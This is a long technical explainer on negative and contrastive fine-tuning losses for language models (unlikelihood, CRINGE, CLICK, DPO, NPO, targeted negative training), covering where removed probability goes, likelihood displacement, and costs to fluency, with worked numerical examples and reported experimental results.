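Unlikelihood and CRINGE barely improved on clean data. CRINGE was slightly worse than clean data on the validation prompts (0.512 against 0.507), so its small advantage here is probably due to chance.

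In addition to a loss, Arora and colleagues' Director uses a second output layer that estimates, for every possible next token, the probability that the text would still be acceptable. During generation, the model multiplies each token's ordinary probability by this estimate raised to a chosen power, then rescales the results. Zheng and colleagues used a power of 10, so an estimate of 0.9 multiplies a token's probability by 0.35 and an estimate of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.001. Such strong filtering probably explains why Director's replies were much less varied. It also means part of the improvement comes from changing how the model generates text, not from training alone.

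CLICK's result may not be due to its loss alone, because the methods probably also differed in their training data. CLICK's negatives were BlenderBot's own samples. The dataset also contains 26,396 toxic chatbot replies that people had labelled. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies where the "toxic" samples for unlikelihood and CRINGE came from, but they were most likely these labelled replies. If so, those two methods trained against text that BlenderBot itself might rarely have produced.

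CLICK had two further advantages. The same classifier labelled its training pairs and scored the test, and the team tried a grid of three loss weights and four margins for CLICK but only three loss weights each for unlikelihood and CRINGE. The lowest weight they tried for unlikelihood worked best. The pairing rule explains little of the difference, since CLICK with random pairing still scored 0.105.

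A year earlier, Adolphs and colleagues had gotten much better results from the weaker methods. They measured the share of safe replies that a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model gave to toxic prompts.

| Method | Safe replies (%) |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 |
| Director | 95.2 |
| CRINGE, with further training on its own replies | 99.9 |

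The two experiments used different prompts, measures and baselines. Adolphs and colleagues compared each method with a model that had no safety training, so unlikelihood's gain of 27 percentage points includes whatever the good examples contributed. Zheng and colleagues used a baseline already trained on clean data.

The last row suggests that the source of the negatives matters a great deal. With the same loss, the share of unsafe replies fell from 5.5% to 0.1% after Adolphs and colleagues added the model's own labelled replies to the training data. They, too, used one classifier for both labelling and testing, but a check with a separate toxicity detector also favoured their method. The extra round also meant more training, which may explain part of the drop.

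In the CLICK experiments on GPT-2, unlikelihood cut the share of repeated three-token sequences from 65.2% to 13.4%, compared with 7.4% for CLICK. Unlikelihood may have worked well on repetition after failing on toxicity because repeated tokens are easy to identify as bad, or because the established recipe for reducing repetition includes training on the model's own continuations.

CLICK is strong evidence that combining self-generated negatives, a classifier and a hinge loss works, but weak evidence that the hinge loss is better than the alternatives. A fair test would train a model with each loss on the same self-generated replies, with equal tuning, and score the results with a classifier that wasn't used in training. Until that is done, the data available for training is a better guide to choosing a loss than the reported scores.

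| Loss | Push on the negative | When the push ends | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed likelihood | Constant | Never | Negatives |
| Unlikelihood | p on each bad token's logit | Fades as the token becomes rare | Negatives, ideally with the bad tokens marked |
| CRINGE | p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺) on each token's logit | Fades as the token falls behind the model's alternatives | Negatives, and a model that suggests good alternatives |
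| Hinge (SLiC, CLICK) | Constant | When the gap reaches the margin | Pairs |
| BRIO | Depends on how many comparisons fall short of their margins | When every comparison meets its margin | Several ranked candidates per prompt |
| DPO | β · σ(−βG) | Fades as the gap grows | Pairs and a reference model |
| NPO | 2σ(−βF) | Fades as the negative falls | Negatives and a reference model |

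## Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so when training makes a bad output less likely, other outputs must become more likely. A contrastive loss depends only on the gap between the two replies in a pair, so training can move probability to a third reply. That reply may be a paraphrase of the positive or worse than the negative.

### One step against one token

Reversed likelihood, the simplest negative loss, minimizes log p, where p is the probability of the bad token. The derivative of log p with respect to the bad token's own logit is 1 − p. With respect to the logit of any other token i, it is −pᵢ. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so a step of size η has two effects:

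- The bad token's logit falls by η(1 − p).
- Every other token's logit rises by ηpᵢ.

The other logits rise because strengthening a competitor also shrinks the bad token's share, and a likely competitor shrinks it most.

Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and suppose that D, the least likely, is the bad one. With η = 1, the step has this result:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
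|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.687 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.254 |
| C | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.054 |
| D (bad) | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.005 |

B and C lost probability even though their logits went up, because their exponentials grew by only 35% and 8% while the sum of the exponentials in the softmax grew by 59%. A's exponential grew by 82%, so A gained 0.087 in probability, of which 0.015 came from D and the rest from B and C. If the step had only lowered D's logit, A, B and C would all have gained a little.

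For a small step, an untargeted token gains only if its probability is above a threshold:

Σⱼ pⱼ² − p

The sum runs over all tokens, including the bad one, and is large when a few tokens hold most of the probability. In the example it is 0.457, so the threshold is 0.437 and only A is above it. If all tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and every untargeted token gains. A very likely bad token makes the threshold negative, so all the others gain. The next table shows one step with η = 1 against each token in turn.

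| Bad token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| A | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.810 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.705 | 0.261 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| D | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.054 | 0.005 |

A bad token that starts out likely becomes unlikely as training continues, and further steps then take more probability from other tokens. After three steps against B, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.978, 0.004, 0.015 and 0.003. C and D have each lost more than 80% of their probability, although no step targeted them. Real training uses much smaller steps, but it takes many of them.

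The choice of loss changes the size of the step. DPO and NPO multiply η by a weight that shrinks as training succeeds. Unlikelihood training moves the logits in the same directions as reversed likelihood, but it multiplies every change by p/(1 − p). For D this factor is about 0.02, so unlikelihood training hardly lowers D's probability and hardly changes the probabilities of the other tokens.

### The squeezing effect

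*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this transfer of probability to the model's most likely token the squeezing effect. It proves that, when only the final layer of a network is trained, a training step against one token always lowers that token's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other token. How the remaining tokens change depends on the starting probabilities. Squeezing is strongest when the model already gives most of its probability to one token and the bad token is unlikely, and a higher learning rate makes it stronger.

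A simulated classifier that chooses among 50 options illustrates where the removed probability goes. When every option had a probability of about 0.02, a training step to lower one option's probability spread the removed probability evenly over the rest. In a second version, the classifier strongly favored options 5 to 11. A step against option 11, its top choice, moved probability to three other favorites and left the unlikely options almost unchanged. A step against option 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of option 11 and lowered that of every other option, including the other favorites.

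Fine-tuned language models resemble the second version, because only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens make sense in most positions. Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs that people or other models had written. They tracked the log-probabilities of the positives, the negatives and paraphrases of both. All eventually fell, the negatives fastest.

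To find the missing probability, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the model's top choice for the next token at each position in the positive reply. Over eight passes through the data, the sum rose from −113 to −63. This sum isn't the log-probability of any particular reply, but its rise shows that the model was giving much more probability to its top choices, whether or not they belonged in a good reply. Such a model is more likely to repeat itself, so training against bad replies can make repetition worse.

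A further experiment tested whether unlikely negatives were the cause. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on the negatives as well as the positives, which made the negatives more likely, and then ran DPO as usual. During DPO, the model's most likely tokens gained less probability than in the standard procedure, and the other replies lost less. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on positives alone, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Its win rate with Claude was lower after two passes (52%) and six (54%). The result supports their explanation, although the extra fine-tuning also gave the model twice as many examples.

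Self-generated negatives should cause less squeezing, because a model mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability. But the token that makes a reply bad can still be an unlikely one, and a training step against it raises the probability of the most likely token at that position. This probably happens more often with methods that search for very rare bad replies, such as RePULSe.

DPO's fading weight gives only partial protection, because DPO at first pushes down a negative that was already very unlikely as strongly as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to such "easy" negatives. The loss on these pairs is small, but the negative's part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large and noisy. A hinge loss avoids this for pairs that already meet the margin.

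### When the good reply becomes less likely too

The gap in log-probability between the positive and negative replies can grow while both become less likely, as long as the negative falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as training that reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the positives. The displacement is benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the positives, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

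Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask the model whether it would make a certain statement, with a one-token answer. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 such prompts. Each run then trained the model with DPO for 100 updates on one prompt and one pair of answers. They repeated this for ten prompts, excluding runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table shows the largest fall in the positive's probability during training, averaged over the runs, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

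| Model | Preference | Positive's probability | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | no | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | – |
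| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Most of the gains in probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a space in front, which a user would hardly notice. The exceptions were cases where the positive and negative had similar meanings. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 after five updates, and "Yes" was among the three words that gained the most in all eight stable runs.

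The harm was less widespread and less lasting than the table may suggest. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the three biggest gainers after five updates in only two of ten runs, and "Yeah" in one. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three in one of five runs. By the 25th update, OLMo-1B's probability had moved to variants of "no". With IPO, another contrastive loss, "Yes" was still the biggest gainer at the 25th update, and "no" replaced it only by the 100th. The experiment shows that training on a preference for one answer can temporarily raise the probability of its opposite, even with a single prompt and one-token answers, and that the fault would remain if a developer stopped training during that period.

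### Why preferring No can raise Yes

Squeezing alone can't explain these results. When the positive and the negative are alternatives at the same position, the positive's logit rises by η, the negative's falls by η, and their pushes on all other tokens cancel. If only the final layer learns, the positive must therefore become more likely, as Razin and colleagues proved. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, but expect squeezing to dominate when the two tokens follow different text, as they usually do in longer replies past the point where the replies diverge. Some later papers conflate squeezing with likelihood displacement, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

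The explanation for the one-token case involves the layers below the final one, which turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. The final layer holds a list of the same length for each token, called its unembedding. The model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the two lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the positive's unembedding minus the negative's, which changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a nonzero dot product with that direction.

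In this invented example, each unembedding has two numbers, the first for negative meaning and the second for mildness. The training direction is No minus Never, or (3, 1) − (4, −1) = (−1, 2), and the step size is 0.2.

| Token | Unembedding | Dot product with (−1, 2) | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | −1 | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Never | (4, −1) | −6 | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
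| Yes | (−3, 1) | 5 | +1.0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

"No" started out twice as likely as "Never" and ended up more than five times as likely, so the loss fell. But "Never" is a stronger negative than "No", and moving away from "Never" also means moving away from negative answers in general, so "Yes" gained the most. The example leaves out changes to the unembeddings, which would help "No".

Razin and colleagues proved that the positive token tends to lose more probability when its unembedding is more closely aligned with the negative's, and that the tokens that gain most are those best aligned with the positive's unembedding minus the negative's. They then split this difference into a part along the positive's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. With No as the positive and Never as the negative in Gemma-2B, the parts had lengths of 0.16 and 3.14, so almost none of the update went toward making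 No itself more likely. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases.

The analysis assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes the change at a single moment. In a real network, all the embeddings depend on shared parameters, so the theory is a simplification. Its value depends on whether it predicts what happens to real models.

### A score for pairs that are too similar

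For longer replies, the hidden embeddings of the two replies matter as well as the unembeddings. Razin and colleagues used them to define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings across all positions of the positive, H⁻ is the same sum for the negative, and the dots are dot products. The first term measures how much the two replies have in common, so it indicates how much training against the negative also lowers the positive's probability. The second term represents how strongly training on the positive raises that probability. Suppose H⁺ is (4, 2). If H⁻ is (5, 3), the score is 26 − 20 = 6, which suggests that the positive will lose probability. If H⁻ is (1, 5), the score is 14 − 20 = −6, and the positive is more likely to gain probability.

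The exact formula from the theory gives each product of embeddings its own coefficient, which can be positive or negative. On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in the tested models and datasets, so CHES sets them all to 1. Computing the score takes one run of the model over the data and no training.

The team tested the score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, with the same three base models. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its positives lost, with no exceptions. In the groups with the lowest scores, the positives gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the outcome, and neither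 did the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone.

CHES also depends on length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer negative adds more positive terms and raises the score. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a full recipe for crab bisque as the positive and a 16-token fragment as the negative. Filtering by this score would tend to keep pairs with long positives and might teach the model to write longer replies. A length-normalized version avoids this by averaging the embeddings in each reply instead of summing them.

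### An attempt to increase refusals that reduced them

Likelihood displacement did serious damage in an experiment that resembles training on self-generated negatives. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They trained on 85% of a set of 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse. Each model wrote two replies to every request at temperature 1, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

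If only one of the two replies was a refusal, it became the positive. Otherwise, the positive was the reply that a reward model scored higher. The models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. The team then trained each model with DPO for one pass through its own pairs, or only about 12 updates of 32 pairs each.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training requests before DPO and 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the requests held back for testing. Before training, Llama refused in both of its replies to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

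The cause seems to be the same as in the one-token experiment. Two refusals have a lot in common, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other and of refusals in general. The refusal rate dropped after training only on pairs of two refusals, as it had on the full data. It also dropped after training only on pairs with no refusals, where the loss raised the probability of one harmful reply relative to another. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results.

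The team then compared three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores (about 18 pairs). The second added an ordinary fine-tuning term on the positives to the DPO loss. The third replaced the models' own replies with replies from various other models. Its positives were refusals identified by people, and its negatives were harmful replies. The table shows how each kind of training changed the average log-probability of the positives.

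| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate by more than the fine-tuning term did, even though the positives still became much less likely. The probability they lost presumably went to other refusals. The filter mostly kept pairs of one refusal and one harmful reply, from which the model can learn the intended distinction. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

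The experiment may exaggerate the danger or the benefit of the score. The team used the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss, which was ten times the usual setting in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. They did not compare the filtered pairs with a random 5%, so part of the improvement could come from training on much less data. A developer could remove most of the problematic pairs without computing CHES by discarding every pair whose two replies have the same label. CLICK's pairing rule already has this effect.

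The experiment also qualifies the advice to pair replies of similar likelihood. Two replies that are about equally likely but mean very different things make a useful pair. If two such equally likely replies also have similar hidden embeddings, however, training can lower the probability of both.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

The positive's log-probability can fall even when training is going well. Most open-ended prompts have a huge number of good replies, and the positive is only one of them, so a model that comes to prefer another good reply is still answering well. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved how well models follow general instructions, and they conclude that displacement is probably harmless in many such cases.

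Displacement is much more likely to do harm when few replies are acceptable. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so probability removed from a correct solution will likely go to a wrong one. Several earlier studies found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and Razin and colleagues interpret these results as displacement of this kind. Refusal is an intermediate case, because there are many ways to refuse, but a model that moves away from refusing altogether can only comply.

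For a fault such as toxicity, displacement is harmless if the probability moves to fluent text without the fault. The danger is greater when the model's most likely alternatives have the same fault. If the most likely alternative to an insult is another insult, a training step that lowers the probability of the first raises that of the second. A developer cannot rule this out from the loss or the log-probabilities of the training pairs. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how the probability of any given reply changes, but found it hard to use the formula to predict which kinds of replies will become more likely. A developer therefore has to sample from the trained model and label the outputs.

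### From one step to a whole run

The softmax derivation describes one training step, but a run has thousands, and most losses use negatives together with positives. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect of one negative step need not persist over a whole run. Ren and Sutherland tracked log-probabilities through complete runs and found that the model put more probability on its most likely tokens. Because the loss had both positive and negative parts, their measurements don't show how much of this change came from the negatives.

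To separate the two, Wang and colleagues developed a method called endpoint probing. After training has finished, the final model answers a set of new prompts, and its answers serve as the endpoints. The researchers then go back to checkpoints saved during training and measure whether each part of the loss was moving the model toward these endpoints or away from them. The score is a dot product of two gradients:

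δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

L_end is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the endpoints, and L is the part of the training loss being scored. A positive score means that a small step on L makes the final answers more likely. Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) for the endpoints, (3, −1) for the positive part and (−1, −1) for the negative part. The positive part scores 2·3 + 1·(−1) = 5 and the negative part scores 2·(−1) + 1·(−1) = −3, so the whole loss scores 2. The scores agreed almost perfectly with the actual effect of a step when the team compared them.

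The results differed between methods:

| Method | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Toward the endpoints throughout |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | Toward the endpoints | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from a different dataset | Toward the endpoints early, away later | Away early, toward the endpoints later |
| PPO and GRPO | Toward the endpoints | Away from the endpoints |

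NPO uses only negatives, yet it moved two small Llama models steadily in one direction, as one would expect if each step redirects probability consistently. The DPO results come from models with 2.8 and 1.7 billion parameters. In the larger model, on prompts like those in its training data, the positives accounted for most of the movement toward its final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the negatives accounted for most of it later in training. Early on, the negatives pushed the model away from its final answers, but removing them in that phase lowered the win rate, so they seem to act as a useful restraint.

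PPO and GRPO train on fresh samples as the model changes. GRPO rewards each sampled reply relative to others for the same prompt. In both methods, the negative part consistently opposed the positive part and roughly cancelled its movement toward the endpoints. Wang and colleagues suggest this keeps the model trying alternatives, but they acknowledge that their scores can't show whether it finds better ones. Single tokens can still do damage in these methods. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the step-by-step analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before the model trains on them.

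Endpoint probing shows which part of the loss led the model to its final answers, but it does not measure whether those answers are good. If DPO turned refusals into compliance, the harmful replies would be the endpoints, and a positive score for the negative part of the loss would mean the negatives helped cause the harm. Nobody has yet reported such a test on the refusal experiment. It would show whether pushing against one refusal weakened the others throughout training, as the theory predicts for a single moment.

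## What it costs in fluency and general quality, and how to limit it

Training a model against bad outputs also changes its other outputs, because the probability taken from the bad ones shifts to them. The side effects include odd wording, less variety and lower scores on tests unrelated to the fault. Most remedies add a loss term that limits how much part of the model changes, but a strong limit usually preserves more of the bad outputs too.

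### Worse at predicting text, better at writing it

Perplexity is the usual measure of how much this training harms fluency and general quality. It is the exponential of the average −log p per token, so a perplexity of 24 means that the model typically gives the next token a probability of about 1 in 24. Developers measure the trained model's perplexity on human text to see how well it predicts what people write, and a larger model's perplexity on the trained model's output to see how unusual that output is.

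In their repetition experiment, Zheng and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 (124 million parameters) predicted Wikipedia text. They also used MAUVE, which compares model-written text with human text and gives a score near 1 if the two are alike. Their baselines included Quark, which tags training text by quality and then prompts the model with the best tag.

| Method | Perplexity on human text | Top choice correct (%) | Repeated three-token sequences (%) | MAUVE |
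|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.2 | 39.6 | 65.2 | 0.03 |
| Quark | 26.2 | 41.6 | 30.6 | 0.74 |
| Unlikelihood | 28.6 | 38.4 | 13.4 | 0.69 |
| CLICK | 31.8 | 38.8 | 7.4 | 0.93 |

CLICK raised the model's perplexity on human text by 31%, but the text the model generated became far more like human text, as measured by MAUVE. Both can happen because perplexity depends on the exact probability the model gives to every word a person wrote, while MAUVE depends only on what the model writes. The model used greedy decoding here, so only the most likely token at each step affected MAUVE.

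Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to a word it has just used, 0.40 to the word a person would write, and 0.10 to all other words combined. Greedy decoding picks the repeated word. After training, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, with the 0.50 spread over many words. Greedy decoding now picks the human word, although its probability has fallen and the perplexity at this position has risen from 2.5 to 3.3.

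The accuracy figures fit this explanation. CLICK's top choice matched the human text almost as often as before, so the order of the most likely words changed little while their probabilities became more even. Zheng and colleagues also attribute the higher perplexity to more spread-out predictions, which they think are probably a side effect of reducing repetition. When human raters compared continuations of 100 prompts, they preferred CLICK's overall in 39% of judgments and unlikelihood training's in 25%.

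Ordinary training does worst with greedy decoding, so the gain in MAUVE would probably be smaller with nucleus sampling. Flatter predictions could even make plain sampling worse, because it would pick unlikely words more often. The team did not measure repetition with either sampling method.

In the toxicity experiment, CLICK's replies had somewhat higher perplexity than those of the model fine-tuned on clean data, but readers would probably not notice much difference. Raters compared CLICK with five other methods, though not with the model fine-tuned on clean data. In each comparison, the share who found CLICK's replies more fluent was within five percentage points of the share who found the other method's more fluent. High output perplexity also doesn't always mean poor writing, since the scoring model will give a cheerful continuation of a gloomy prompt a low probability even if it is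 well written.

### How much weight to give the contrast

CLICK limits the damage by continuing ordinary training on good text at the same time. Its total loss is

L = L_LM + α · L_CL

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on acceptable text, L_CL is the hinge loss on the pairs, and α is a weight. The ordinary loss pushes the log-probability of each good text up with a strength of 1. The hinge pushes each reply in a pair with a strength of α until the gap reaches the margin. So α controls how hard the contrast pulls against ordinary training, and the margin controls how long it keeps pulling.

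Like a larger margin, a larger weight lowers toxicity but slightly reduces fluency. The best weight was 0.5 for toxicity, 0.3 for repetition and 0.1 for sentiment. For toxicity, this was again the largest value the team tried, so the experiment does not show how large the weight could get before the model's writing got much worse.

### Targeted negative training

In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) train the model toward its old distribution with the bad token's probability set to zero and the others rescaled to sum to 1. This target specifies exactly what should replace the bad token, which continued training on good text doesn't do.

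This is the smallest change that removes the token, if KL divergence measures the size of the change. Let b be the bad token's old probability, and let k be any distribution that gives the token zero probability. Then

D(k ‖ p_old) = D(k ‖ p_target) − ln(1 − b)

The term ln(1 − b) is the same for every k, and D(k ‖ p_target) is smallest, at zero, when k equals the target. For the four-token example with B as the bad token, the target looks like this:

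| | A | B (bad) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old distribution | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Target | 0.857 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| After three steps of reversed likelihood | 0.978 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

In the target, A is still 7.5 times as likely as C, but after three steps of reversed likelihood it is about 65 times as likely.

To train toward the target, the method uses the original model's outputs, with the bad tokens marked. At each position, it computes the full next-token distributions of both the original model and the model in training. If the token is bad, the loss is the KL divergence between the target and the distribution of the model in training. For all other tokens, the target is the original model's distribution, so the model learns to stay as it was.

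With one direction of the KL divergence, the update to each logit is proportional to the target probability minus the current one. The first step is then the same as in unlikelihood training: B's logit falls by 0.30 and the others rise in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, this lowers C's probability from 0.080 to 0.075. On the second step, the targeted loss raises C's logit by 0.039, because C is well below its target of 0.114. Unlikelihood training raises it by only 0.019, because its loss depends only on B's probability.

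Zhang and colleagues tested this on T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model that they had trained to reply to online comments. A classifier that marks toxic words found them in 8.2% of its replies. They tried each method at many strengths and compared the methods at settings that cut toxicity by at least 75%. BLEU here measures overlap with the model's replies from before the update, so it shows how much the replies changed, not how good they are.

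| Method | BLEU | Replies left unchanged (%) | Toxic replies (%) | Replies with a stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 100 | 8.2 | 4 |
| Reversed likelihood | 13.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 37.1 | 20.4 | 1.7 | 1,122 |
| Targeted at bad tokens, ordinary likelihood elsewhere | 39.2 | 22.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Targeted at every token | 61.1 | 40.1 | 1.9 | 3 |

Reversed likelihood and unlikelihood also used ordinary likelihood on the acceptable tokens. Without it, the models wrote nothing but gibberish after a few steps.

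Using the target only at bad tokens (fourth row) almost eliminated the stray question marks that unlikelihood had put into about 5% of replies, but the model still changed nearly as much as it did under unlikelihood. Most of the gain in similarity therefore came from matching the old distribution at the harmless tokens. Even the best version altered 60% of the original replies, although only 8% of the original replies were toxic.

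The method did less well at reducing invented names and other unsupported details in news summaries, which the team detected with a rule that looks for each name in the source article. When invented details were cut by at least 75%, the reported targeted version had a BLEU score of 49.2, against 50.3 for unlikelihood, though it produced fewer stray question marks (67 against 324). Filtering the training data, by fine-tuning further on summaries without invented details, gave a lower BLEU score of 48.0 and only reduced the rate of invented details from 21.3% to 13.6%.

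With the larger PaLM 2 1B, targeted training gave the better trade-off only up to a cut of about 50%, and larger cuts were hard to achieve. The older losses could achieve larger cuts while staying closer to the original summaries, but they introduced many more obvious glitches. The comparison covers only one model of this size, so it is unclear whether the method suits much larger models.

The main practical obstacle is getting token-level labels. Someone must mark which words are toxic or invented, and the classifier that did this for toxicity was only moderately accurate. The method also treats a bad phrase as bad from its first token, which can suppress harmless phrases that start the same way. Rescaling raises the probability of every unmarked token, so if C is also an insult but nobody marked it, its probability rises from 0.080 to 0.114. The developer can mark and remove C in a later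 round, since deleting tokens in any order leads to the same target.

### A fine-tuning term on good text

Most contrastive methods use labels that mark only a whole reply as bad, so they need less precise safeguards. The simplest is an anchoring term such as CLICK's L_LM. BRIO needed one, and in the refusal experiment described earlier, a fine-tuning term kept the positive examples from becoming less likely.

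*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines such a term with two other safeguards: a floor under the probabilities of rejected tokens and a pair of margins that switch the contrast off. Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on general preference data. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, Gemma3-4B scored 4.71 after fine-tuning, 5.15 after DPO and 6.15 after SLIME. The other two models also scored higher on this test with SLIME than with DPO. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Llama3.2-3B scored higher with DPO (11.1 against 9.7).

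Removing the fine-tuning term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, about the same as DPO's score. Removing any other part lowered it by 0.25 to 0.41. Changing one exponent in the formula for the floor moved the score by 0.3 to 0.5 with no clear pattern, so differences of that size may be noise. The experiment gives good evidence that the fine-tuning term helps, but the evidence for the other parts is weak.

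The choice of anchoring text matters too. SLIME uses the positives from the pairs, while CLICK uses separate replies that people had labelled as non-toxic. If a classifier mislabels some toxic replies as positives, a fine-tuning term on the positives will make those toxic replies more likely. Human-labelled text is therefore a safer anchor when the label function is unreliable.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

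DPO has a built-in restraint, the parameter β, which controls how far the model may move from the reference. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) varied β while training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with DPO. Average performance on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge peaked at about β = 0.02 and fell sharply as β was lowered further. At β = 0.002, the model had lost almost all of its ability.

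A moderate β doesn't stop the positives from becoming less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) traces this to the shape of the penalty. Let t be a reply's new probability divided by its reference probability. The KL penalty sums t · ln t over all replies, weighted by their reference probabilities, and t · ln t is lowest at about t = 0.37 rather than at t = 1. This does no harm when the sum covers all possible replies, because their probabilities add up to 1 and cannot all fall together.

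The DPO loss, however, includes only the two replies in each pair. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only those two replies. The best solutions to that problem give each reply at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some other reply has at least as high a reward. This condition nearly always holds because there are so many possible replies.

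Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses the penalty (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The resulting loss is DPO with β divided by t, so if a positive's probability halves, its β doubles. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, they found that SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO and performed competitively.

This restraint also applies to the negative. With β = 0.1 and an unchanged positive, the formula's push against the negative is almost zero once the negative is about 30 times less likely than at the start, while DPO's push would still be at more than 80% of its initial strength. A 30-fold reduction could be enough for a common fault, but a developer who needs more would have to choose a smaller β.

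Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, restrain the pair's total instead. Let P̄ be a reply's probability per token, meaning the geometric average over its tokens. Their penalty is

λ · [ln((P̄(y⁺) + P̄(y⁻)) / (P̄_ref(y⁺) + P̄_ref(y⁻)))]²

where λ is a weight. The harmless and toxic replies from the earlier example have per-token probabilities of 0.219 and 0.135, a total of 0.354. If training lowers them to 0.165 and 0.050, the total is 0.215 and the penalty is 0.25λ, so it pushes both back up. If the toxic reply falls to 0.050 while the harmless one rises to 0.304, the total is unchanged and there is no penalty.

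Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a reply was typically about 10. This helps explain how a model can keep writing well while the probability of whole good replies falls sharply. The penalty acts mainly on these tokens, because its gradient is largest for the least likely tokens. It raised this model's AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 20% and its scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%, in relative terms.

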